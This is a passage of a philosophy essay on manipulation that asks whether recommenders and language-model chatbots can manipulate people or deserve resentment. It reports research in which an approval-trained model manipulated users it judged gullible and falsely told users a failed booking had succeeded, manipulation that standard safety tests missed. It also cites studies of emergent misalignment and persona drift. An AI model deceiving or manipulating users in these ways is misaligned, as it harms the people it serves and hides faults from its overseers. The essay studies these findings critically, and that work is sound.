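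This is weak evidence, because the participants could not choose injustice as an answer. People can also recognise something reliably without knowing what defines it. Klenk replies that it would then be a mystery why people are so competent, but native speakers reliably recognise grammatical sentences without knowing what makes them grammatical.

So Klenk's definition is probably both too broad and too narrow. His distinction between manipulative and manipulated behaviour is still useful, because the father and the psychiatrist can complain about how they came to act without blaming the person who influenced them.

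### A dilemma about blame

If manipulation is wrong only when the manipulator's attitude is culpable, then the four-year-old does nothing wrong. The same may be true of Joan and of the woman whose partner is packing, although the targets in all three cases have complaints much like those of other people who are manipulated. If the attitude need not be culpable, manipulation can be wrong even when the manipulator is blameless, and we may be inclined to explain the wrong by what happens to the target instead. Either way, manipulator-centred explanations seem to explain less than their defenders claim.

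One response is to accept that blameless manipulators do nothing wrong. On this view, a father who corrects a two-year-old may only be trying to stop him from becoming an unpleasant ten-year-old. This explanation is less plausible for adults, since the woman's partner seems to object to something she is doing now, not to what she might become.

A better response is that the attitude must be the kind that normally deserves blame, though a particular person who has it may have an excuse. In the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2023), James Goodrich defends a theory of excuses that supports this response, though he doesn't discuss manipulation. In his example, a lifeguard called Anne slips out of a training session to smoke and misses the instructions for reviving infants. Later she gives a drowning baby the wrong kind of CPR, and the baby dies. On Holly Smith's view, a person is culpable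 for a wrong act only if it arises from reprehensible desires or aversions. This implies that Anne is not culpable for giving the wrong CPR, because she was trying to save the baby. Goodrich thinks that the wrongness of an act can be enough to explain why someone is culpable for it, unless an excuse prevents this. He compares this to striking a match, which explains why the match lights, even though it would not have lit if it had been wet.

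So the four-year-old's attitude can help make his remark wrong, while his age keeps him from being culpable for it. But the excuses Goodrich discusses concern the quality of the agent's will, so they suit people like Anne who meant well. A defender of manipulator-centred explanations can't say that the boy's attitude excuses him if it also makes his act wrong. She needs excuses of another kind, such as immaturity or illness, which P. F. Strawson thought could exempt people from blame altogether. Goodrich's account of culpability leaves room for these, since he says it is compatible with many theories of excuse.

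As for the other half of the dilemma, an attitude can help explain a wrong even when nobody is to blame for it. Suppose a six-year-old breaks a vase and says that his brother did it. Because he knows this is false, he has lied, and his brother has a more serious complaint than if the boy had been sincerely mistaken. The boy's intention makes this difference even if he is so afraid of his stepfather that no one would blame him for lying.

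The same is true of the second Joan. Her relatives accept the gifts on the understanding that she wants nothing like guilt in return, so they are not getting what they thought they were, whether or not she realises it. Her aim also explains why they are the ones with a complaint. In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, Manne contrasts manipulation with a case in which Frank gives Jane earrings he has stolen. Jane may disapprove, but the victim is the person he stole them from. Joan's relatives are in a different position from Jane, because they are the people Joan is trying to affect.

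On this answer, the manipulator's attitude explains only part of the wrong, and sometimes only a small part. If the four-year-old had merely been repeating something he heard on television, his father would still have lain awake. The son's attempt to manipulate him gives the father one further complaint, but a minor one because the boy is so young.

When nobody has any relevant attitude, a manipulator-centred explanation gives no reason to think that anyone has been wronged. This seems right about the mechanical parrot, since Othello suffers a terrible misfortune because of the parrot but no injustice. It is less obviously right about the chatbot that tells a subscriber she will regret cancelling. The chatbot produces this sentence because training rewarded it for keeping subscribers, whereas the parrot's sentences are random.

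## Whether a designed system can hold the manipulator's stance

The cancellation chatbot's sentences, unlike the parrot's, depend on the effect that such sentences had during its training. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the chatbot a manipulator. Anyone who explains the wrongness of manipulation by facts about the manipulator must also find something in the chatbot that could play the role of the salesperson's attitude.

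### Four answers

Many accounts imply that machines cannot manipulate, because manipulation requires intent. In "Digital Manipulation and Mental Integrity" (2022), Geof Keeling and Christopher Burr point out that Baron requires a manipulator to intend to get his way, and that Noggle's 1996 account requires "a certain kind of insincere, conniving intention". They think it dubious at best to attribute such states to software, but they still object to some of its influence. They imagine two online casinos that use the same kind of program to predict which users are gambling addicts. One shows those users advertisements for free mental health services, while the other offers them free bets. Keeling and Burr argue that the free bets are wrong because they deprive users of some of the conditions they need to make authentic choices. So a philosopher can deny that the program has intentions and still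 condemn its influence, but she then has to explain what is wrong with it by reference to the target or the people who run the casino.

At the other extreme, one might say that manipulation needs no mental state. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) supports this with an imaginary engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos that will interest people, as measured by how long they watch. After training, the algorithm shows Americans videos urging insurrection and gun advertisements. Some viewers like the videos, and others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer never expected this, so he doesn't seem to have been trying to manipulate anyone. Yet it is tempting to say that something has manipulated the viewers who are repelled.

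However, defining manipulation as any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making makes the category far too broad. Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger in a restaurant who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed Daniel's reasoning just by sitting there, but has not manipulated him.

Jessica Pepp and her co-authors respond by adding a condition in "Manipulative Machines", according to Cardiff University's summary of the paper. On their account, something manipulates people only if it tends to bypass their rational decision-making and is there partly because it has this tendency. The stranger's face would look the same whatever it did to Daniel, while the algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching for longer than they would rationally have chosen. This concept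 of manipulation is looser than Noggle's or Baron's, but Pepp and her co-authors think the algorithm literally falls under it.

Sven Nyholm more cautiously holds that such systems exert an influence like manipulation, and that we may speak as if they manipulate us. Cohen's account also allows for something in between, because he thinks manipulation comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the features that make an influence more manipulative include exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, not being transparent, having unwanted effects, and intending to work the target like a mechanism. The Instagram algorithm could have most of these features without the intention. One could then call its influence fairly manipulative without settling whether it counts as manipulation.

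The remaining answer, from Klenk (2024) in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, is the only one that tries to keep the manipulator's stance without requiring the manipulator to have a mind. Klenk says both parts of his definition can be understood in terms of functions. An influence has a goal if its function is to affect people, and it is indifferent if revealing reasons is not the function of the means. His example is the "watch next" option on a video site, which is there to get people to watch another video.

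Klenk and Pepp's group agree about the insurrection videos but disagree about more informative ones. Suppose an algorithm that maximises viewing time finds that some people watch longest when it shows them careful lectures on constitutional law. Nothing bypasses these people's reasoning, so on the Pepp account the algorithm does not manipulate them. On Klenk's account it does, because it would have shown them anything else that held their attention equally well, like his politician who gives good arguments because they win votes.

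### What explains a recommender's choices

To decide whether a recommender is indifferent, we need to know why it shows a person one video and not another. Keeling and Burr describe such systems as maximising expected reward. If the viewer is in state *s* and the system shows her video *a*, its expected reward is

E(*a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × R(*s*, *a*, *s′*),

where the sum is over the states *s′* that might come next, P is the probability of each, and R is the reward for reaching it. Here the reward is the number of minutes she watches.

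Suppose Lena has just searched for "lower back pain" and the system has three videos to choose from. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she either watches a video to the end or leaves after one minute.

| Video | Length in minutes | Chance she finishes it | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physiotherapist demonstrates exercises | 12 | 50% | 6.5 |
| A patient describes a failed operation | 14 | 60% | 8.8 |
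| A man claims that doctors are hiding the cure | 15 | 80% | 12.2 |

The system shows Lena the man with the hidden cure because 12.2 is the largest number in the last column. The numbers come from how Lena and people like her have behaved before. The calculation doesn't include her reasons for doing exercises or avoiding surgery, which could affect the result only by affecting how long she watches.

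Now suppose Omar makes the same search, but his history suggests he will almost certainly finish the physiotherapist's video and abandon the other two. He gets the exercises, and his back improves. The explanation of his recommendation has the same form as that of Lena's, although only his video reveals good reasons to the viewer.

A system of this kind also has to experiment. It can't fully predict what people will watch, so it sometimes shows a video with a low expected reward to collect more data about the viewer. If Lena is shown the physiotherapist's video one evening for this reason, she benefits, but the system chose it to test her habits rather than to show her anything about her back.

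Someone might object that the aim of revealing reasons can be present earlier, when the designer chooses what the system will maximise. Suppose a hospital wants its patients to understand their treatments. Patients who watch its videos for longer understand more, so it builds a recommender that maximises viewing time. The aim of revealing reasons explains why the hospital chose this measure, and so it partly explains every recommendation. If frightening videos turn out to hold patients longest, the hospital has chosen a bad method for a good purpose, like Tom, whose neighbour couldn't follow his chart of infection rates. Whether we call the recommender indifferent then depends on whether we consider only its measure of success or also the hospital's reasons for choosing that measure. The hospital's aim seems to count more in favour of the hospital than of the recommender, which would produce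 the same list for an owner who only wanted to sell advertising.

Klenk suggests testing for indifference by comparing what a system shows someone with what it would have shown her if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A difference suggests indifference. By this test Lena's video counts against the system, but Omar's doesn't, although the system treated them the same way. The test also counts against a system that tries to inform people but does it badly. A better test would vary one thing at a time. An engineer could keep the predicted viewing time of two videos equal, make one much more informative, and see whether the system's preference changes. If it never does, whether a video informs anyone makes no difference to what the system shows.

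### A thermostat in a shop

An ordinary thermostat also operates without regard to reasons, since it turns on the heating at 19 degrees whatever anyone in the room has reason to do. Klenk can exclude it because its function is to change the temperature, not to influence people. But suppose a shopkeeper connects a thermostat to the till, and it tries different temperatures until it finds the one at which customers spend the most. Its function is now to influence people, and the aim of revealing reasons explains none of its settings, so it satisfies both parts of Klenk's definition.

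It would be strange to say that the thermostat disregards the customers, even if we should perhaps accept that the shopkeeper manipulates them with it, or that the thermostat itself manipulates them. A man who sees an injured stranger and walks on disregards her, but a man who sleeps through the same scene on a passing train doesn't, because he was in no position to take her into account. The thermostat is never in such a position, so it lacks concern for the customers' reasons only in the way that a stone does.

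"Indifference" can mean either this lack of concern or an attitude of disregard. Human manipulators usually have both, so we seldom need to separate them. Priya complained that Martin could have asked himself what she needed to know about the fund, and didn't. Nobody could make that complaint about a thermostat. The functional reading of Klenk's view may therefore let us identify manipulation by machines without finding anything in the machine that helps explain why the manipulation is wrong.

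Klenk can reply that he never relied on indifference alone to explain the wrong, since he also appeals to norms that require persuasion in certain settings. He imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells the user, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." If users are entitled to have a health assistant give them reasons, this message seems to violate the norm whatever is going on inside the assistant. But that norm concerns what the assistant says to people, so an explanation based on it is no longer manipulator-centred.

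The thermostat example also suggests why it is hard for Klenk to avoid classifying all generative AI as manipulative. If indifference is only the absence of a certain aim, then every machine that influences people is indifferent until somebody builds that aim into it.

### Representing a person's reasons

A recommender contains much more information about people than a thermostat, but Lena's recommender predicts what she will watch, and nothing in it need correspond to the fact that exercise would help her back. Language models are different. If asked what a person should think about before ending a subscription, the model behind the cancellation chatbot will probably mention the price, how often she uses the service and whether she can rejoin later. So it represents her reasons, at least in the sense that it can produce and work with them. When the chatbot tells her instead that she will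 regret leaving, its answer doesn't depend on those reasons, although it could have.

This is closer to disregard. We might say that a system functionally disregards someone's reasons if it represents those reasons, could use them to choose what to say, and chooses on some other basis. The thermostat fails the first condition, and the recommender probably does too.

The second condition is hard to verify. A model's ability to list a subscriber's reasons in one conversation does not show that it represents them while it is trying to keep her subscribed in another. Similarly, a doctor who could recite a drug's side effects in an exam may not think of them at the bedside, and we would be more inclined to call her forgetful than callous.

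Even a model that satisfied all the conditions might lack something the salesperson has. He knows what it is like to waste money, and he could have let the woman's situation matter to him. A swindler may represent a widow's reasons in great detail because he needs to know which of them to keep her from thinking about. His attitude is objectionable because her reasons ought to matter to him and don't. It is unclear whether anything matters to a language model in this sense, and its skill at describing reasons is poor evidence either way, since it learned from text written by people to whom reasons do matter. Functional disregard has the structure of the manipulator's attitude, but a defender of a manipulator-centred explanation still has to say why that structure is enough.

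### Models trained on approval

AI researchers have a more practical interest in this subject. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) drew attention to manipulation that a system's designers do not intend, and to the difficulty of defining and measuring it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such manipulation in the laboratory.

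The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and trained it further to win approval from simulated users. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The four settings were conversations resembling therapy, help with booking tickets, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

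Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the model began to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In the booking setting, the booking software returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all.

One experiment divided the therapy users into two groups. Users in the first group rewarded the model for encouraging them, and their background text implied that they were gullible or too dependent on their chatbot therapist. The others rewarded good advice, and their background text implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

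The resemblance to the administrator who catches his colleagues just before a class is weaker than it seems. The researchers had set up the experiment so that harmful replies earned approval from one group and good replies earned it from the other, and the texts contained clues about who was who. A system that maximises approval in these conditions will treat the groups differently, just as the recommender treated Lena and Omar differently. Targeting shows that the model's behaviour is sensitive to signs of vulnerability, but not that the model has any view of vulnerable people.

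The booking experiment is better evidence of functional disregard, though people have discussed it less. The error message is in the model's input, so the fact the user most needs is available when the model gives her different information. This makes the model harder to compare with the forgetful doctor.

Williams and colleagues also gave trained models a hidden scratchpad to reason on before answering. Some of the reasoning was consistent with a strategy of manipulating users, but more often the models produced justifications for whatever training had rewarded, which the researchers call "motivated reasoning". If we take the scratchpads at face value, these models are less like Iago than like the fourth Ben, who always finds a new and respectable reason why Anna should sell the house. But the scratchpad may be a poor guide to the process that produces the answer, just as people's accounts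 of their own motives are often unreliable.

The experiments measured a disposition, meaning how a model tends to behave across many conversations of a certain kind. No people took part, so the results don't show how the disposition affects people, and the model is now old. The results on detection may stay relevant for longer. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety training to the process improved the scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. So a model can have such a disposition without showing it on the tests developers commonly use.

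### Disregard for the truth

In 2024 Klenk extended his comparison with Frankfurt's bullshitter to generative AI. "Machine Bullshit" (2025), by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, tries to measure how far language models disregard the truth. Their Bullshit Index compares a model's claims with its "beliefs", which they estimate from the probability the model gives to a statement when asked about it directly. The index is one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two. It is near 1 if the two are unrelated and near 0 if the claims closely follow the beliefs. It is also near 0 if the model reliably asserts the opposite of what it believes, because a liar's claims depend on his beliefs too.

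Liang and colleagues tested models on several sets of tasks, including a new set of 2,400 scenarios involving 100 AI assistants. They found that training on human feedback made bullshit significantly worse. Asking models to reason step by step also increased some kinds of bullshit, particularly empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

This is useful evidence against treating language models as elaborate thermostats, because a thermostat has no estimate of the truth that its output could be disconnected from. But the index measures disregard for truth, whereas Klenk's manipulator disregards whether people see their reasons. The fundraiser with the carefully checked figures would have an index near 0. A chatbot could also become perfectly truthful and still choose which truths to tell for their effect. The index also doesn't measure whether anyone believes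 the bullshit.

### Manipulation by a current model

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, measures both what a model does and how it affects the people it talks to. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then gave their opinion again. They could also act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

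About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, whose covert goal was to move them in a particular direction. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. Akbulut and colleagues call the frequency of these tactics the model's propensity, and the change in people's beliefs and behaviour its efficacy.

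On public policy, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four measures, with no significant difference between the version told to manipulate people and the other version. More generally, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, and the results varied between topics and countries.

This supports separating a manipulative disposition from its effects, as manipulator-centred explanations do. If we had only the changes in people's opinions, we could not tell which version of the model they had talked to. But the propensity score does not measure the manipulator's stance. The paper defines manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing people's capacity to reason, but it counts tactics, and a tactic can be used innocently. A doctor who frightens a smoker with a scan of a diseased lung appeals to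 fear, and the fear is appropriate. Klenk makes this point about text in general. "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, and nobody can tell which from the words alone.

The covert goal makes the scores even harder to interpret. The researchers regard the version without explicit instructions as showing the model's more intrinsic tendency to manipulate, but even there they had given the model a goal that the participants didn't know about. An actor who plays a swindler convincingly shows that he can do it, and perhaps that he doesn't mind being asked. To learn whether he tends to swindle people, we would have to watch him when nobody has given him the part. The audit of companion apps came closer to this, because the auditors gave the companions no covert goal, though the apps' makers may have.

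The cards also pose a problem for Klenk. Their makers selected the statements to favour one side, so on his view people may have manipulated the control group too, using the cards.

### Can a trained persona have a vice?

Developers now train models to have a character, which raises the question of whether a model could have Baron's vice of manipulativeness. A vice has to be stable and involve more than behaviour.

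Research on language models has found something like stable traits. In "Persona Vectors" (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for patterns of activity inside models that correspond to being evil, being sycophantic and making things up. They measured the difference between a model's internal activity when it was displaying a trait and when it was not. Adding this difference back into the model made it display the trait, and further training that shifted the model in the same direction tended to produce the trait too. So when a model flatters people in a hundred different conversations, a single feature of the model may help to explain all of them. Psychologists usually can't show this much about people who fill in the Short Dark Triad questionnaire.

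Traits in models can also spread from one activity to others, as character traits do in people. In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and praised tyranny in conversations unrelated to code. This seems to fit Aristotle's view that people become unjust by doing unjust things.

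In other ways the traits are unlike vices. A user can often change a model's manner by asking it to play a different character, whereas a manipulative person can't stop being manipulative just because someone asks him to. "The Assistant Axis" (2026), by Christina Lu and colleagues, found that models can drift away from their usual helpful persona during a conversation, particularly when it resembles therapy or turns to the model's own nature. A person who stopped being kind whenever someone confided in him would hardly have the virtue of kindness, but he might not have the opposite vice either, and we would say that his character was unformed.

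It is also unclear what part of a designed system would have the vice. Iago is manipulative, but Shakespeare need not have been, and neither is a copy of the play. A persona is somewhat like a character in a play, with the model as its author or its actor. The comparison is limited because Iago can only deceive Othello, while a chatbot's persona talks to real subscribers. People who took marriage advice from an actor who stayed in character as Iago would not be comforted to learn that the malice was fictional.

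Anthropic and OpenAI have published descriptions of the character they want their models to have. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec says that the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. The constitution comes close to calling for the aim that Klenk's manipulators lack, and the third Ben would have failed its disclosure test.

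These documents are evidence of what the companies intend, though a model may turn out differently. But they bear on Klenk's worry that all generative AI is manipulative. If a developer rewards a model for helping people see their reasons, and the training works, the aim of revealing reasons helps explain what the model says. The model would not be indifferent in Klenk's functional sense, even if it cared about nothing. If the developer also rewards it for keeping people in conversation, both aims will help explain what it says, as with the doctor who draws a diagram partly to save time.

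Aristotle allowed that eyes and horses can have virtues, meaning that they can do their work well. In this sense, a model that flatters lonely people to keep them talking has a vice, because it is bad at what an adviser or companion is for. A horse that throws its rider also has a vice in this sense, but we correct it without supposing that it lacks respect for the rider. Baron's manipulative person has a worse fault, because he could have seen his friends as people with their own decisions to make.

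## Whether resentment fits a manipulative AI system

Suppose the woman who kept her subscription discovers that the chatbot's training rewarded it for retaining customers, and that this is why it warned her she would regret cancelling. She is furious with it. She might be right to resent the chatbot as she would resent a dishonest salesperson. Or she might be making the same mistake as a rider who swears at her horse after landing in a ditch, though the rider is unlikely to bear the horse a grudge.

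### Strawson on resentment

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) asked whether people would have to stop blaming one another if determinism were true (roughly, if earlier events settled everything anyone does). His answer drew on what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which people feel when they are involved with each other. He thought these attitudes respond to the quality of a person's will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference that his conduct shows. If a man treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. People also feel indignation on behalf of others, and guilt about how they themselves have treated someone.

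Strawson thinks that in some cases, such as a deliberate snub, the injury lies mostly or entirely in the offender's attitude. This may be true of some manipulation. If voters resent Klenk's politician even though she gave them good arguments, they probably resent her attitude toward them, since they have little else to complain about.

Strawson distinguishes two ways of showing that resentment is out of place. An excuse shows that an injury did not express ill will or disregard. If a surveyor's lie leads Ben to tell Anna that the roof is about to collapse, she shouldn't resent him for misleading her, though she could still resent him for other things. An exemption concerns the person instead of the injury. If Ben has advanced dementia, Anna has reason to suspend her ordinary demands on him altogether.

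When we exempt someone, we tend to move from the participant attitude, in which we are open to resenting him and being grateful to him, to the objective attitude, in which we see him as someone to manage, treat or train. We may still fear, pity or even love him. But Strawson says we can't quarrel with him, even if we fight him, and can at most pretend to reason with him. We can also take this attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, for example for relief from "the strains of involvement".

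Many manipulators take the objective attitude toward their targets. The third Ben, who hides his gambling debts, handles Anna while pretending to reason with her. She may resent him for not treating her as a participant when she treated him as one. The woman can't have quite the same complaint about the chatbot unless it was capable of treating her as a participant.

### Feeling resentment and having reason to feel it

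The woman may be frustrated or disappointed rather than resentful. Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020) classes these as objective attitudes, and people can feel both about a car that won't start. To find out whether she feels resentment, we could imagine that the company quietly corrects the chatbot and refunds her money. This should satisfy her if she is only frustrated, but if she still wants the chatbot to admit what it did to her, her feeling is closer to resentment.

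Even if she resents the chatbot, her resentment may not fit it. An emotion fits when its object is the way the emotion presents it, so fear fits a dangerous dog but not a harmless one. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, points out that someone who decides her anger is unfitting may still feel it.

Resentment can also be useful without being fitting. If someone offered the woman £100 to resent her kettle, she would have a reason to try, but the kettle would still not be guilty of anything. Similarly, when philosophers defend blame on the ground that it regulates behaviour, Strawson replies that its efficacy is "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as we understand it.

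### The case against resenting a machine

One can argue as follows that resentment does not fit the chatbot:

1. To resent someone is to take her conduct to show ill will or disregard, and to demand better of her.
2. So resentment fits only something that has a will capable of disregarding people and that can grasp and answer a moral demand.
3. Current AI systems have no will of this kind.
4. They can't grasp or answer a moral demand either.
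5. So resentment does not fit current AI systems.

Either the third or the fourth step alone would be enough for the conclusion, so a defender of resentment has to reject both or weaken the second. Tollon reaches a similar conclusion by treating AI systems as exempt. He thinks a machine, like a small child, is the wrong kind of agent for the usual ways we hold people responsible, at least for now, and that we should take the objective attitude towards it.

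The second step should require only that the target was able to grasp the demand when he acted. If Anna found out about Ben's debts only after his funeral, her resentment would still be fitting. Psychopaths are a harder case. If resentment fits a cruel man who has never understood why other people's suffering matters, then ill will is enough by itself, and the fourth step is irrelevant. But many people who fear and condemn such a man would agree that there is no point in expecting him to see what he has done, and this is close to the objective attitude.

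### An apology from the chatbot

Now suppose the woman writes, "You only said that to keep my money." The chatbot apologises, admits that it had no evidence about people who cancel, gives the reasons for and against cancelling, and doesn't press her again. This looks a lot like answering a moral demand. According to Strawson, someone who asks for forgiveness acknowledges that others might properly resent the attitude he showed, and repudiates it for the future.

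The apology alone is weak evidence, because the chatbot might have apologised whatever she said. She could test this by accusing it of something it didn't do, such as insulting her. If it apologises for that too, it is responding to her displeasure, not to whether her complaint is fair. Frightened employees also apologise this way, but they usually know they have done nothing wrong.

The reasons for exempting the chatbot from resentment are stronger. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, doubt that people can have a real moral conversation with a system like ChatGPT, partly because it can't explain or justify how it reached its decisions. But the fourth Ben, who sincerely believes that he is worried about the roof, can't explain his decisions either, and we still make some demands of him. It seems more important whether the chatbot can tell a good complaint from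 a bad one and treat the good one as a reason. Language models can often do this when they read about a quarrel between other people, so we can't assume that they never do it when the complaint is about their own conduct.

Whether the chatbot has repudiated anything depends on what changes. If it gives the same warning to another subscriber a minute later, it is like a salesperson who apologises to one customer and then misleads the next. If the company retrains it after reading the complaint, it will treat everybody better, but only because people at the company accepted the complaint. No single agent has heard the complaint, accepted it and acted on it from then on. A system would come much closer to being such an agent if it remembered criticism, rejected it when it was unfair, and otherwise changed how it treated everyone. The fourth step therefore seems true of the cancellation chatbot,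 but its truth depends on how engineers happen to have built the chatbot.

### Is a functional will enough?

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue against the third step. They compare Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit. Each comes upon a man lying in a dark, narrow lane. Stopping would cost money and nobody is watching, so each runs him over. Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations, and they think the same is true of Tesber.

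Altehenger and colleagues rely on a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which an agent is blameworthy if he acts as he does because he desires something wrong or bad, or because he lacks a desire for what is right or good. These desires must be intrinsic, meaning that the agent wants the thing for its own sake. Altehenger and colleagues argue that an AI system can have intrinsic desires on most theories of what a desire is. On Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory, to desire something intrinsically is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. If Louis is learning to dance and his partner's smile strengthens whatever movement he has just made, he intrinsically desires that people smile at him. Many AI systems learn in a similar way.

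Companies usually finish training a model before customers talk to it, so the copy of the cancellation chatbot that the woman is using may have no active learning system. On this theory, it would then have no desire to keep her subscribed, which is an odd result. A theory that identifies desires with dispositions to act avoids this result, but it makes desires so easy to have that the shopkeeper's thermostat would seem to want the customers' money. If lacking a desire for the good were enough for a bad will, the thermostat would also be blameworthy. To avoid that conclusion, Altehenger and colleagues would probably need to require something like functional disregard.

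Even if the argument about Tesber succeeds, it doesn't show that resentment is fitting. Altehenger and colleagues defend only what they call attributability blame, which is thinking badly of an agent because of its conduct and disapproving of what it did. They say this response doesn't involve resentment or indignation. So the woman might correctly call the chatbot manipulative and disapprove of it, and still have no more reason to resent it than before.

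Altehenger and colleagues report that Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson-King go further, holding that decision-making algorithms can give too little weight to certain groups and that resentment and indignation can be appropriate responses. Suppose a bank's program treats refusing a loan to a reliable borrower from a poor district as a minor error. A borrower who learns this could well feel that the program has too little regard for her interests. But if the bank chose the weighting, the attitude she objects to seems to be the bank's. If nobody chose it, it is less clear that anyone or anything has that attitude, though the program still treats her unfairly.

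### Anger at the makers

*Rage Against the Machine* (2023), a post on the Blog of the APA, describes how LinkedIn manipulates its author into spending more time on the app. It then considers whether people who rage at a machine are really angry with the people who made it, which would make their anger an ordinary reactive attitude towards persons. The post doubts that such feelings are only about the designers, and doubts even more that feelings directed at the machines themselves are irrational.

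We could test the explanation by changing what the woman knows. Suppose she learns that the developers had worked hard to prevent this kind of pressure and it appeared anyway. If her anger fades, it was probably aimed at them, but not if she forgives them and still resents the chatbot. People may well differ here. In the study by De Freitas and colleagues, the needy farewells turned readers against the app's maker as well as the app.

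On this explanation, resentment is fitting only if the chatbot's makers showed ill will or disregard, which depends on facts about the makers rather than the chatbot.

### Danaher's retribution gap

Sometimes resentment will fit neither the machine nor its makers. In "Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap" (2016), John Danaher argues that this will happen more often as robots become more autonomous and cause more harm. People who are harmed tend to look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish, but a robot is not a suitable object of retribution, and its manufacturers and programmers may not be culpable enough to deserve it. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap. He worries that people will fill it with scapegoats, or lose confidence in the law when it punishes nobody.

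A responsibility gap exists when nobody is morally responsible for a harm. A retribution gap also requires that people want someone to suffer for it. Altehenger and Menges doubt that this desire is worth satisfying. They reject the idea that it is good in itself for guilty people to suffer, and they add that blame probably can't harm current AI systems, which plausibly have no painful experiences. Danaher's worry remains, however, because people may look for a scapegoat even if their desire for retribution isn't worth satisfying.

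The gap may often be smaller than it looks in commercial manipulation. A firm that tested its chatbot's warnings and kept the ones that retained customers is more to blame than a careful manufacturer whose robot goes wrong. The gap is more plausible when harmful persuasion emerges from training that reasonable people had checked.

### Blame without desert

Even if an AI system deserves nothing, there may be reasons to blame it. Altehenger and Menges argue that blame has valuable functions besides retribution. By blaming, people can change behaviour, start a conversation about what happened, protest against it, signal their values, and adjust a relationship. Some of these functions don't require the target to understand anything. People still protest against what American slaveholders did, although the slaveholders are dead. If a self-driving car endangers pedestrians to save its passengers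 time, a bystander who condemns it can show the pedestrians that she is on their side. Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, though they accept that the risk of letting a guilty designer or company escape attention may outweigh this reason.

Most of this is persuasive about criticism, but the woman can criticise the chatbot, warn her friends about it and cancel her subscription without resenting it. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as partly a consequentialist about holding people responsible, and if that is right, the objective and participant attitudes may be closer than they seem. But a practice can be worth having for its effects even if something other than effects justifies the reactions within it. Refereeing, for example, exists to make games go well, but a referee shouldn't award a penalty because it would please the crowd.

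Using blame to correct an AI system also has a practical danger. When Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' approval, it learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation. A system that learns directly from people's anger might likewise learn to avoid provoking it, perhaps by manipulating them less obviously. A child who is blamed for lying may also learn only to lie better, but his parents hope he will eventually understand why lying is wrong. Altehenger and Menges suggest that a human supervisor could assess people's complaints before anyone reprograms the system, which seems safer than letting the system learn directly from the complaints.

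### How people actually react

Experiments suggest that people blame machines, though usually less than they blame humans. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 40 undergraduates play a game with a humanoid robot called Robovie. The robot misjudged each student's performance and denied them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more than a vending machine.

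Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,559 people in two studies about harm caused by automated systems. Participants wanted to punish the systems, even though they attributed hardly any mental states to them and didn't expect punishment to achieve deterrence or retribution. This is good evidence that people have the desire Danaher describes, and it suggests that they are unsure what the punishment would be for.

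In other studies, people's reactions depend on the attitude they think is present, as Strawson would expect. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) ran six studies on sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they were less inclined to see the algorithm as prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible. In three studies by Minjoo Joo (2024), people who saw an AI system as having a humanlike mind blamed it more.

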